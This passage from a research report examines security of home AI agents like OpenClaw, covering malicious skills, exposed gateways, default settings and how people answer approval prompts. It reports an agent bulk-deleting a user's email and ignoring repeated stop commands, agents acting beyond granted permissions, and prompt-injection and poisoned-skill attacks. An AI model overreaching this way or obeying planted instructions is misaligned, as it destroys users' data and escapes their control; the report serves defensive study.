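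The access category, which accounts for 35.3% of the problems, includes agents that went beyond the permissions their operators thought they had given, as well as strangers getting in through the gateway. Each distinct weakness in a post is a separate entry, so one post that complained about an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, readable passwords and missing logs was counted several times. Some posters were passing on news rather than describing their own experience, such as the one who warned of "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways". Akhond and colleagues say they did not verify the reports as exploitable flaws, so their percentages describe what people raise in public.

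### Skills that steal

A malicious skill can do harm without an exposed gateway or a software bug. Suwansathit and colleagues analyze one disguised as a stock-price tool. Its instructions listed a helper program as required and included a place to download it. The agent presented this to the operator as an ordinary setup step, and anyone who followed it installed the attacker's software. The attacker hosted that software on other sites, so a scan of the skill's own files would not have found it. A sandbox or an approval prompt would not have helped, because the operator ran the program outside the agent.

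*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that only about 10% of skills in the collection included code files as of 31 May 2026, so text is often all there is to inspect.

Security researchers began counting malicious skills in late January. The security company Koi (2026) found 341 among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%, and by 16 February had found 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites an analysis by the security group Antiy CERT that had already found at least 1,184 by 5 February. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for the first few weeks. Much later in the year, *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157, or just under 1%.

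These figures don't establish a fall from 17% to 1%. The collection grew more than twentyfold between Koi's first audit and the one by Zhao and colleagues, so the same number of bad skills would have become a much smaller share. The teams also used different standards. Zhao and colleagues used a scanner to pick out candidates, then tested and checked them by hand, so the 627 excludes anything the scanner missed. *Technical Report* (2026) gives a more cautious count of 76 highly malicious skills, all confirmed by hand. It doesn't claim that this is the full total, because its team had no time to review everything its detectors had flagged. It counted copies of the same skill separately.

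Scanners raise many false alarms, so checking their results by hand matters. In *MalSkills* (2026), a scanner flagged 620 skills across seven skill collections, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Nearly 90% of those 400 stole data. The review also found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three collections that already had security checks, including ClawHub.

A few people did most of the early damage. Antiy CERT traced the 1,184 malicious skills it found to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Removing those accounts would have helped a great deal, but they were easy to replace because ClawHub required only that an account be more than a week old.

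The skills in this campaign installed programs that collected model keys, passwords saved in browsers, and cryptocurrency wallets. Fortune (2026) reported that the group OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake trading tools that infected computers. None of these sources gives the number of victims, and download figures can't be used to estimate it because the attackers inflated them to push their skills up the rankings. MITRE describes a demonstration in which researchers exploited flaws in the site to make their own poisoned skill look trustworthy, and it reached over 4,000 downloads within an hour.

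Code that operators never chose can also harm them. Zheng and colleagues describe an early 2026 attack on Axios, a code package used in OpenClaw deployments. The attacker took over the maintainer's publishing credentials and released a malicious version. A security team then found evidence that the malicious code had run on affected machines. Avoiding every skill on ClawHub would not protect Nora from this kind of attack.

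### The inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked it to review the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

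The real inbox was far larger, and its size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue. Compaction lost Yue's instruction to wait, and the agent began clearing out old mail in bulk. Within about three minutes, Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything", and then "STOP OPENCLAW" from a phone, but the agent carried on. Yue had to run to the Mac mini to stop it.

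Accounts of the damage vary. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, says it deleted hundreds of emails.

This is a single case, but it is unusually informative because Yue published the messages and explained the cause. Her only safeguard was a sentence in the conversation, which the software could drop without anyone noticing. Weeks of successful testing did not reveal the problem because the small test inbox never grew long enough to cause the failure. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", yet few operators know more about how such systems fail. The Pruitts' arrangement is nearly the same, and Nora could not run to the computer from the dental practice.

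Akhond and colleagues quote similar but less detailed complaints. One user connected an agent to Discord and Telegram and reported that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another woke up to find that an agent stuck in a loop had used about two million tokens in six hours. Tokens are the units of text that model companies charge for.

### Which route has the best evidence

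Several teams manually checked malicious skills in a public collection that ordinary operators use and found working theft programs. The number of people who lost something is unknown.

There is plenty of evidence that strangers could get in through exposed gateways, but little that criminals have done harm this way. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, and SiliconANGLE (2026) took this to mean that some of those environments had already been compromised. That may be right, but it doesn't show that attackers got in through the agent. If the server is rented, the breach activity may also date from when a previous customer had its address. According to TechIntelPro, the security company Intruder said it had observed attacks that led to stolen credentials and unauthorised actions. If Intruder is right, this is confirmed harm, but the claim is second-hand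 and comes from a company that sells protection.

Most evidence on hostile content comes from experiments. MITRE describes a demonstration in which researchers at the company HiddenLayer built a web page that planted lasting instructions in an agent and let an attacker send it further commands. MITRE rates prompt injection as "demonstrated" and attacks through poisoned AI software as "realized", its word for techniques that attackers have used in practice. The ratings also draw on cases outside OpenClaw. Prompt injection may have real victims who are hard to find. Researchers can count bad skills in a public collection, but a hostile email is in one person's mailbox, and the recipient may never connect it with a key that leaks a week later.

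The clearest individual case of harm comes from overreach, and no one disputes that it happened. No one knows how often overreach happens, because people post about their agents when something goes wrong, and no one has counted the inboxes that agents have tidied without incident.

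## Do people change the security settings they are given?

Most people keep the security settings that come with a product unless a setting blocks something they want to do. Nora Pruitt's OpenClaw agent came with strict limits on who can contact it, but with command approval and the sandbox turned off. If she behaves like most people, she will never turn on command approval or the sandbox, and she will keep the strict limits until one of them blocks something she wants to do.

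People tend to keep the settings they are given, which researchers call the default effect. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in people who run AI agents at home. The best evidence comes from other protections that ordinary people can change, mainly two-step login, router and camera passwords, and the settings on privately run servers.

### Few people switch a protection on

Two-step login requires a second proof of identity after the password, usually a code from a phone. For years the large online services offered it free but left it off by default. *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2015 measurement that put adoption at no more than 6.4% of Google users, and Dropbox's own figure of under 1% in 2016. In 2018, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka put Google's adoption at under 10%, according to Security Affairs. At Twitter, 2.3% of active accounts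 had it in the second half of 2020, according to SecurityWeek.

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves and not from surveys, in which people may overstate their good habits. But the figures are counts of accounts, and people value some accounts more than others. Someone might protect their email but not a Twitter account they use to follow a football club.

Golla and colleagues tested whether better wording would get more people to turn on two-step login. They showed a prompt at the top of the Facebook news feed to US users who did not yet have it. Their first experiment covered 697,212 people and compared nine versions of the text, each with a button marked "Turn On". About one person in a hundred clicked the button on the plainest version. A headline about what users could do to protect themselves raised the odds of a click by 33%, and a sentence explaining when Facebook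 would ask for a code raised them by 28%. With both changes, about two people in a hundred would click, and clicking only started the set-up.

The experiment probably understates how many people would turn the protection on when first offered it, because it left out everyone who had already done so, and some of the others had probably ignored earlier prompts. Still, it is strong evidence that good wording cannot make up for leaving a protection off by default.

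Newer figures put passkey adoption at several times the older rates for two-step login. A passkey lets a phone or computer prove who the user is, so nobody has to type a password. According to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), 93% of accounts at the participating companies could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. The alliance is the industry body that promotes passkeys, and its figures don't separate people who sought out the setting from people who accepted an offer while signing in. Adoption is probably higher because a passkey makes signing in easier, whereas a code adds a step. The participating companies reported a sign-in success rate 30% higher with passkeys than with traditional methods that use more than one step.

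### Factory passwords on home devices

In late 2016, attackers used the Mirai program to build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, out of home routers, cameras and video recorders. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues used its source code, decoy devices and the traffic reaching 4.7 million monitored internet addresses to work out how it spread. Each infected device contacted random addresses and looked for Telnet, an old service for typing commands into a machine from elsewhere. When it found one, it tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62. That was enough to infect nearly 65,000 devices in the first 20 hours. The botnet then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, with a peak of about 600,000.

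Mirai's list of 62 logins could only work this well if a great many devices still had their factory passwords. We don't know what share of owners had kept theirs, because nobody counted the devices that were protected by a changed password. Owners were not always to blame, since Antonakakis and colleagues describe such devices as "interfaceless", and someone who never sees a settings screen can hardly change the password. The market share and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers largely determined which devices ended up in the botnet. The researchers therefore recommended random default passwords and network ports that are closed by default.

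Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025) surveyed 393 people in August and September 2023 for *Exposed by Default*. Of the 372 who had a router at home, 45.4% had kept the default Wi-Fi or administrator password. Only 34.7% had set up the router themselves, and technicians from the internet provider had set up most of the rest. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and those contacts' acquaintances, and 322 of the 393 responses were in Chinese. Keeping a default password is harmless if the maker printed a different, random one on each router.

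Far more people seem to have changed a router password than turned on two-step login. The most likely explanation is that many routers prompt for a new password during set-up, before the owner can get online. According to Ye and colleagues, set-up is typically the only time anyone has to look at a router's settings, and a growing number of routers now work without it.

Ye and colleagues also tested 40 routers from 14 brands for what they call deep defaults, the preset settings of features that are initially off. If the Pruitts turn on a guest network for a visitor, they get the password and encryption the maker chose, and they will probably never check either. Agents have deep defaults too. For example, OpenClaw's ClickClack channel treats every workspace member as trusted by default.

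### Why a setting stays as it is

People can't change a setting they have never heard of. Dark Reading reported that more than half of the 443 participants in a US survey by Duo Labs had not heard of two-step login. Of the 126 who used it, 54% had started by choice, or about 15% of all participants.

Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) found even less awareness of a more technical protection. They observed and interviewed 45 Windows users, all of whom worked in an administrator account, which gives programs wide powers over the computer. 91% did not know the benefits of a restricted account or the risks of an administrator account. Nora is in much the same position with OpenClaw's sandbox. She has no reason to search for it, because the agent works without it.

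Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though. Everyone who read the Facebook prompt knew the protection existed and had the button in front of them. Some people surely scrolled past without reading it, but it is hard to believe that 99 in 100 did.

Effort probably accounts for much of the rest, but setup time may not be the main part of that effort. One version of the Facebook prompt included a promise that people could turn on two-step login in "just a few minutes", and this had no effect on clicks. Either people did not believe the promise or the time was not what put them off.

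People may worry more about living with the protection. Golla and colleagues cite a survey by Dutson and colleagues of 4,275 people at Brigham Young University, which had made two-step login compulsory a year earlier. Half of them had been locked out of their account at least once. Golla and colleagues also cite Reynolds and colleagues, who analysed millions of login records from two other universities and estimated that the average user spends only tens of minutes a year on the second step. Someone deciding whether to turn it on may well think about being locked out rather than how little time the second step takes on average.

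Protecting an agent takes more work than either. Nora would normally have to install Docker just to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox. Zheng and colleagues cite Pattnaik and colleagues, who analyzed 435,207 public posts by non-expert users and found that they mostly struggled to solve security and privacy problems without help. Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether OpenClaw users do better.

Some people may also keep a setting because they assume the maker chose it well. This is sensible for most products, since the maker knows more than the buyer. There is less evidence for this cause than for the other two. Ye and colleagues showed people a picture of a set-up screen with a conspicuous yellow button for updating the router's software, and 56% said they would tend to press it. On Facebook, adding a grey "Not Now" button beside the blue "Turn On" button raised clicks on "Turn On" by over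 10%.

Both results could mean that people trust the maker's suggestion, or only that they press the button they notice first. The closest to a direct test is another of the Facebook headlines, "Your security is our responsibility", which made no clear difference to clicks. But that headline wasn't a request to leave a setting alone, so the result is only weak evidence about whether people trust defaults.

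With OpenClaw, such trust would mislead people, because the developers' own advice is stricter than their defaults.

### Are people who run their own servers more careful?

Running an agent at home is unusual, so people who do it might take more care over security settings than the average Facebook user does. The most similar group researchers have studied is people who host their own websites, file storage or smart-home controls.

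Gröber, Lenau and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Privacy and Security in Private Clouds*, surveyed 1,505 Americans in 2022, matching the sample to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. They identified 124 self-hosters, people who had set up a private cloud service for personal use on hardware they owned or rented, and estimate that at most 8.4% of the US population self-hosts.

In a follow-up survey of 589 people, Gröber and colleagues compared self-hosters with others of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Self-hosters more often had an IT background, rated their server skills higher, took more interest in how technology works, and were more likely to see themselves as makers or do-it-yourself people. But they were no more worried about security or privacy. The researchers dropped anyone whose answers in the two surveys conflicted, which left only about 80 self-hosters in this comparison, so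 they could have missed a modest difference. They also didn't ask whether people had changed any default security settings.

*To Cloud or not to Cloud*, an earlier study led by Gröber, looked more closely at what self-hosters do, using a survey of 994 users of one popular self-hosting package and 41 interviews. Some people protected their servers very well, but a significant number had no clear approach and relied on general ideas such as firewalls and backups without considering which threats these would stop. Some believed that a small private server was not an attractive target, but Mirai contacted addresses at random and infected any device it could get into.

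Most self-hosters so far have had technical skills, perhaps because others tried and gave up. Version 2.0 made OpenClaw easier to install, so its newer operators probably have less skill than the self-hosters in these studies, and there is no reason to expect them to care more about security.

### When people do change a setting

People have a reason to change a security setting when it blocks something they want to do. In Windows Vista, a feature called User Account Control asked for confirmation before a program made important changes to the computer. Many users disliked it. Steven Sinofsky, who ran the Windows division at Microsoft, admitted that "we possibly went too far", according to InternetNews. Windows 7 let people choose how often the feature notified them. Motiee and colleagues found that 69% of their participants did not use it as Microsoft intended. Neither source gives the share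 of people who turned it off, so this case mainly shows that a strict default can annoy customers enough for the maker to loosen it.

Another strong motive for changing settings is to reach something at home from elsewhere. Among the self-hosters Gröber and colleagues surveyed, about 25% of those who used the smart-home program Home Assistant had made it accessible from the internet, while 59% kept it on the home network. None said they used a virtual private network, which would have let them connect from outside without opening the program to everyone. This group had fewer than 30 people, so the true share who make the program accessible from the internet could be anywhere from about 12% to 39%.

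OpenClaw operators face the same choice if they want to open the agent's control page on a phone. People usually set up the recommended encrypted tunnel from the command line, so opening a port on the router may seem easier to someone with a guide. Censys attributed the 21,639 control pages it found in January to people who had not followed "the cautious path". Some of them surely had changed a safe default to get remote access. But others may have installed the container image, which is open by default, and changed nothing except to publish a port, following a guide. The count doesn't show which was more common.

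The Reddit posts by OpenClaw users suggest what competes with security. Ma and colleagues sorted the posts by the main value at stake in each. Autonomy was the most common at 19.9%, followed by dependability at 19.8% and affordability at 14.0%. Security was in a group of six values about what the agent may access, which also included privacy and control over data. The whole group accounts for about 7,200 posts, or 10%, going by the study's percentages.

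Some of these users limited the agent rather than keep widening its access. One had installed OpenClaw on a rented server so that it could not reach their own files, and another had a firm rule that "nothing sends without a human". People are sometimes willing to add a protection when they understand what it does for them.

Counting posts is a poor way to measure priorities, however, because operators are more likely to write about a large bill than about a sandbox that works. Ma and colleagues also assigned each post only one main value, so they can't say how often an operator weighed security against cost and chose the cheaper option.

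Operators can also lose protection without changing a security setting. After a failure, some users in the posts kept the agent but switched to another model. Resistance to attack depends so much on the model that someone who switches for reliability or price may end up with an agent that is much less resistant, even though its settings page looks the same.

### A thousand households

A simple calculation shows how much the default setting matters. Suppose 1,000 households install the same agent, with one protection they can turn on or off, and that 5% of unprotected households and 1% of protected ones come to harm within a year. All the rates in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for agents.

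| Starting position | What households do | Protected | Unprotected | Harmed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10% switch it on | 100 | 900 | 46 |
| On | 10% switch it off | 900 | 100 | 14 |
| On | 50% switch it off | 500 | 500 | 30 |

Even if half the households switch the protection off, having it on by default protects five times as many as having it off by default. The on-by-default setting would protect fewer only if more than 90% of households switched the protection off.

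This assumes that people who remove a protection are no worse off than people who never had it, which isn't always true. Suppose the protection keeps Nora from opening the control page at work, so she exposes the whole gateway. If all 500 households that override the protection do something similar and their risk rises to 10%, 50 of them come to harm, along with 5 of the 500 that keep it. The total of 55 is higher than the 46 harmed when the protection is off by default. A strict default can therefore do more harm than good if many people want what it blocks and the easiest way around it is dangerous.

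### What to expect of home agents

Most operators will probably leave OpenClaw's command approval and sandbox off. The agent works without them, so nothing prompts people to look for these settings, and turning them on takes effort. Most will probably also leave pairing on, because approving a family member's account is a small job they rarely have to repeat.

People will probably keep the loopback bind if they talk to the agent only through a service such as Telegram, which already works from a phone. They are more likely to change it if they want to use the control page while they are out. People will probably loosen command limits more often on agents that start with tighter ones, such as ZeroClaw, especially if the limits block everyday tasks.

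These predictions are based on other products, and there is little to check them against. Nobody seems to have published the share of home operators who have changed any of OpenClaw's security settings, or compared people who got a protection on by default with people who got it off by default. The counts of exposed gateways don't record who changed which settings.

The default effect could be weaker for agents than for routers. A router's owner may never open its settings page again, but Nora talks to her agent every day, and since September 2026 it has been able to request many lasting changes to its own settings. If people can add a protection by asking for it, more may do so than ever turned on two-step login. But they could remove one just as easily the first time it blocks something they want, and no study has yet shown which happens more often.

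## Will operators read warnings and approval prompts?

People often stop at a warning they rarely see, but they approve most of the requests that an agent shows them every day. Nora Pruitt sees no such requests yet, because OpenClaw doesn't ask by default. If she chose the stricter `guarded` mode, she would have to answer them from her phone at the dental practice. Many agents depend on someone answering such requests well. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 deployed agent systems they analysed.

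### How researchers measure habituation

Habituation is the decline in attention to a warning as a person sees it repeatedly. Someone who has dismissed the same warning forty times without harm has learned to treat it as unimportant, and may dismiss it the next time before reading it.

A high approval rate does not prove habituation. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* points out that a person who clicks past a warning may have ignored it or decided it was a false alarm. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person approves 97. Researchers can distinguish inattention from judgment by hiding a dangerous request among ordinary ones, following the same people for months, or measuring attention directly. Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking and found that attention fell as people repeatedly saw the same security warnings.

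For a warning to work, a person has to notice it, understand it, believe it, care about it and then act on it, according to the model that Felt, Ha and colleagues used in *Android Permissions*. A failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. In 2011 they tested this on the list of permissions that Android phones showed users before they installed an app. They surveyed 308 Android users online, and watched and interviewed another 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the 25 people they watched, 42% did not know the list existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

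Android's design explains part of this. The list appeared at every installation, and the user had to accept all of it or give up the app. An agent's prompt concerns one action that is about to happen, and Nora can refuse it without losing the agent. But it's probably no easier to understand, since it may show only a command. Even with Android's design, 20% of the people in the laboratory could describe in detail an occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

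### Browser warnings that do stop people

People do heed many browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt studied 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox recorded during ordinary browsing in May and June 2013. People continued past only 9% to 23% of the malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the kind of warning. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues also found that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings.

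People more often ignored warnings about a site's security certificate, which appear when the browser can't confirm the site's identity. Firefox users continued past 33.0% of them and Chrome users past 70.2%. A badly configured but honest website can trigger a certificate warning, whereas nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct. Firefox required three clicks to continue and, by default, remembered the exception, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings that appeared more often, but the browsers differed in too many ways for the comparison to show how much repetition mattered. Design clearly mattered, since a later redesign of Chrome's certificate warning helped raise the share of people who heeded it from 37% to 62%.

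Field data don't support the claim by Wang and colleagues that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them. Some older laboratory studies found rates of 90% or more, but browsers have since replaced those warnings, and people seem to be less careful in laboratories. In one experiment that Akhawe and Felt review, 53% of all participants clicked past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords instead of playing a role did so.

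An agent's approval prompts resemble Chrome's old certificate warning more than a malware warning, because they come often, one tap dismisses them, and the action awaiting approval is usually fine. Expertise may not help much. Akhawe and Felt found signs that technically skilled people ignored warnings more often, although they inferred skill from the use of test versions of the browser.

### A simulated day with an agent

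The closest evidence on people like Nora comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which studied 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day, with email and calendar tasks in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and some tidying up in the evening. The session took about 11 minutes on average, including questions before and after the simulated day.

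The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Every participant saw the same plain description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In the first group, participants allowed or refused every action themselves. In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting 8 run automatically and leaving the other 10 to the participant. In the third, participants wrote standing rules before the day began, one for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

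| Who decided | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, with prompts for what it did not allow | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. Their rules could have stopped any overreach not set to "allow", but participants left most decisions for later, setting 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and participants approved 133 (66.8%). Only 15 overreach actions ran because of an "allow" rule.

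Choosing "ask" was often sensible, because a "never" rule on spending would also have blocked the ride to the airport. But every action in the private-information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate there, and 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what would come up that day, and someone setting up a real agent can't either.

It is less clear why these participants approved so much when prompted. People who would refuse any access to private messages could avoid the prompt by writing a "never" rule, which left a more willing group to answer it. That may have inflated the 66.8%, but it can't explain the low total of 39.6%, because that figure also counts everything the "never" rules blocked. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this. Participants in all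 three groups felt about equally in control.

Some participants also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants judged two sample actions in each category. The standing-rules group later saw 56 prompts for overreaching actions they had said the agent should never take, and approved 24 of them.

In the model-review group, the model flagged all seven overreach actions and sent them to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, along with three actions needed for the day's work.

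The approval rates for single actions are percentages of the prompts that participants saw, so for the last group they exclude actions already covered by a standing rule.

| Overreach action | Approved when deciding every action | Approved after model review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
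| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Not every approval of overreach was a mistake, since many people would be glad of a call to confirm their flight. Excluding the airport call, the approval rate among people who decided every action falls from 40.3% to 32.4%. They still approved about one in three of the remaining overreaching actions, such as permanently deleting a work file that nobody had mentioned.

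The exact rates are uncertain. Participants had nothing real at stake, and the browser experiments suggest that people click through more often when they are playing a role. On the other hand, the participants were there to answer prompts and did so for only a few minutes, whereas Nora would be answering them between patients for months.

Group assignment was not fully random either. Yan first assigned people at random, then extended recruitment and put all the later participants in the standing-rules group, where they made up 19 of the 35. This doesn't seem to have caused the result. Among participants from the random stage, standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than deciding every action, compared with 20 points in the full sample. That difference remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between standing rules and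 model review did not. The four categories were also very broad, and people might commit more readily to a narrower rule, such as a spending limit.

### Five unwanted actions

At an approval rate of 40.3%, people would stop most unwanted actions, but an agent that makes several attempts is likely to get at least one approved. Suppose it tries five unwanted actions and Nora has a 40.3% chance of approving each. Her chance of refusing any one is 0.597, so her chance of refusing all five is 0.597⁵, or about 0.076. She would therefore approve at least one about 92% of the time. At the lower approval rate of 32.4%, she would do so about 86% of the time.

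This assumes that the five decisions are independent, which they probably aren't. Someone who approves without reading will tend to approve all five, and a suspicious person will tend to refuse all five. In the most extreme case, 40.3% of people approve every action and the rest approve none, so only 40.3% of people approve at least one. The real figure is probably somewhere between 40% and 92%. Even 40% is far too high if one of the actions deletes all of the family's email.

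### What developers approve

Most other studies of approval prompts are about coding agents, whose users are mostly developers. Developers understand commands better than Nora does, but they see far more prompts.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Both figures are the company's counts of real use, not results from people playing a role in a study. But most requests in ordinary coding are harmless, and the counts don't show how many approvals were wrong.

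Anthropic also ran an experiment that does address this. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. A reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

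The drop is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, not the same people over time. The testers were also working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and the company was promoting the model review that performed better. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in real life, they would still miss most of them.

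Many developers turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It followed 400 people who reviewed code that agents submitted to public projects, using a seven-month dataset of 11,429 reviews. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth than in the first. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would also lead to more approvals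 and fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality directly.

Developers' own accounts are only slightly more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that stopping to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

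Of the same people, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information. Nora gave her agent the family mailbox on the first day because she wanted it to read the mail. Someone in her position can't follow the simplest rule many professionals rely on, which is to keep agents out of their email.

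*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so.

Developers who knew about the dangers did not review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. Telling Nora about the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email might frighten her, but on this evidence it would not reliably make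 her read the next prompt.

Approving actions without reading them has contributed to real damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. The human review step was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to judge the action. Some reports involved both.

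A short prompt can still be uninformative. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, so a person could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving. These reports can't show how often prompts fail, since people rarely publish reports about prompts that worked. They do show that the failures have consequences. Among cases with a known outcome that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 40% had victims who could not recover some or all of what they lost.

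### Fewer prompts

Yan's results are discouraging for the idea that people will pay more attention to each prompt if they see fewer of them. Model review and standing rules both cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 10 or 11, but people in those groups approved more of the overreach they saw. Ten prompts within a few minutes is still a lot, though, and the browser studies suggest that a warning may have to be rare before people take it seriously. Nobody has tested an agent that asks only once a week.

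Zhong and colleagues reduced prompts by making mistakes reversible. They built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts or discards them together. It prompts the user only when the agent tries to read or change something that no rule covers, such as a stored key, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed about as many tasks.

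In 11 other tasks, an ordinary-looking command secretly destroyed files. YoloFS showed the agent a list of what each command had changed, and the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. It accepted the changes in the other 3, but they were still in the holding area, where a user could have rejected them. Because a program answered the prompts, these tests don't show whether people would review the final list any better than they read prompts. YoloFS also works only on Linux and only on files. It could save the Pruitts' tax returns, but it couldn't restore messages that the agent had deleted from the mail company's server.

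### Prompts that describe the consequences

A prompt that describes what will happen is better than one that shows a line of code, but a description isn't enough. Yan's participants saw such descriptions and still approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond their request when they had to approve or reject every action. Someone who reads that the agent is about to delete an old timesheet may think this is useful and forget that they never asked for it. A prompt could also say whether the action was part of the request, but the study did not test that.

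Accurate descriptions are also hard to produce. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories, such as sending or deleting, based on their developers' descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, which block whole categories, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Those tests used ordinary descriptions, but a malicious developer could write a misleading one.

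Some evidence suggests that people check more closely when they have something concrete to look at. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without checking, including destructive commands. However, careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect code changes and to check actions before approving them.

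### Approving a plan

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently give plans more thought. A plan arrives once, while the user is still thinking about the task, and describes the work in ordinary language.

The two percentages don't show that plan approval prevents more harm. A developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or expensive, and the agent can still do something later that wasn't in the plan. For Nora, a plan to "archive newsletters older than a year, delete nothing" would be much easier to judge than a series of commands, but something would still have to make the agent follow it. Yue's instruction to wait was also clear, but the software dropped it from the conversation.

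### Reusing an approval within limits

Many agents offer a choice between "allow once" and "always allow". "Always allow" stops the repeated prompts, but it may permit far more than the user intended. If Nora taps "always allow" when the agent asks to email a form to the school, it could later email a tax return to a stranger without asking her.

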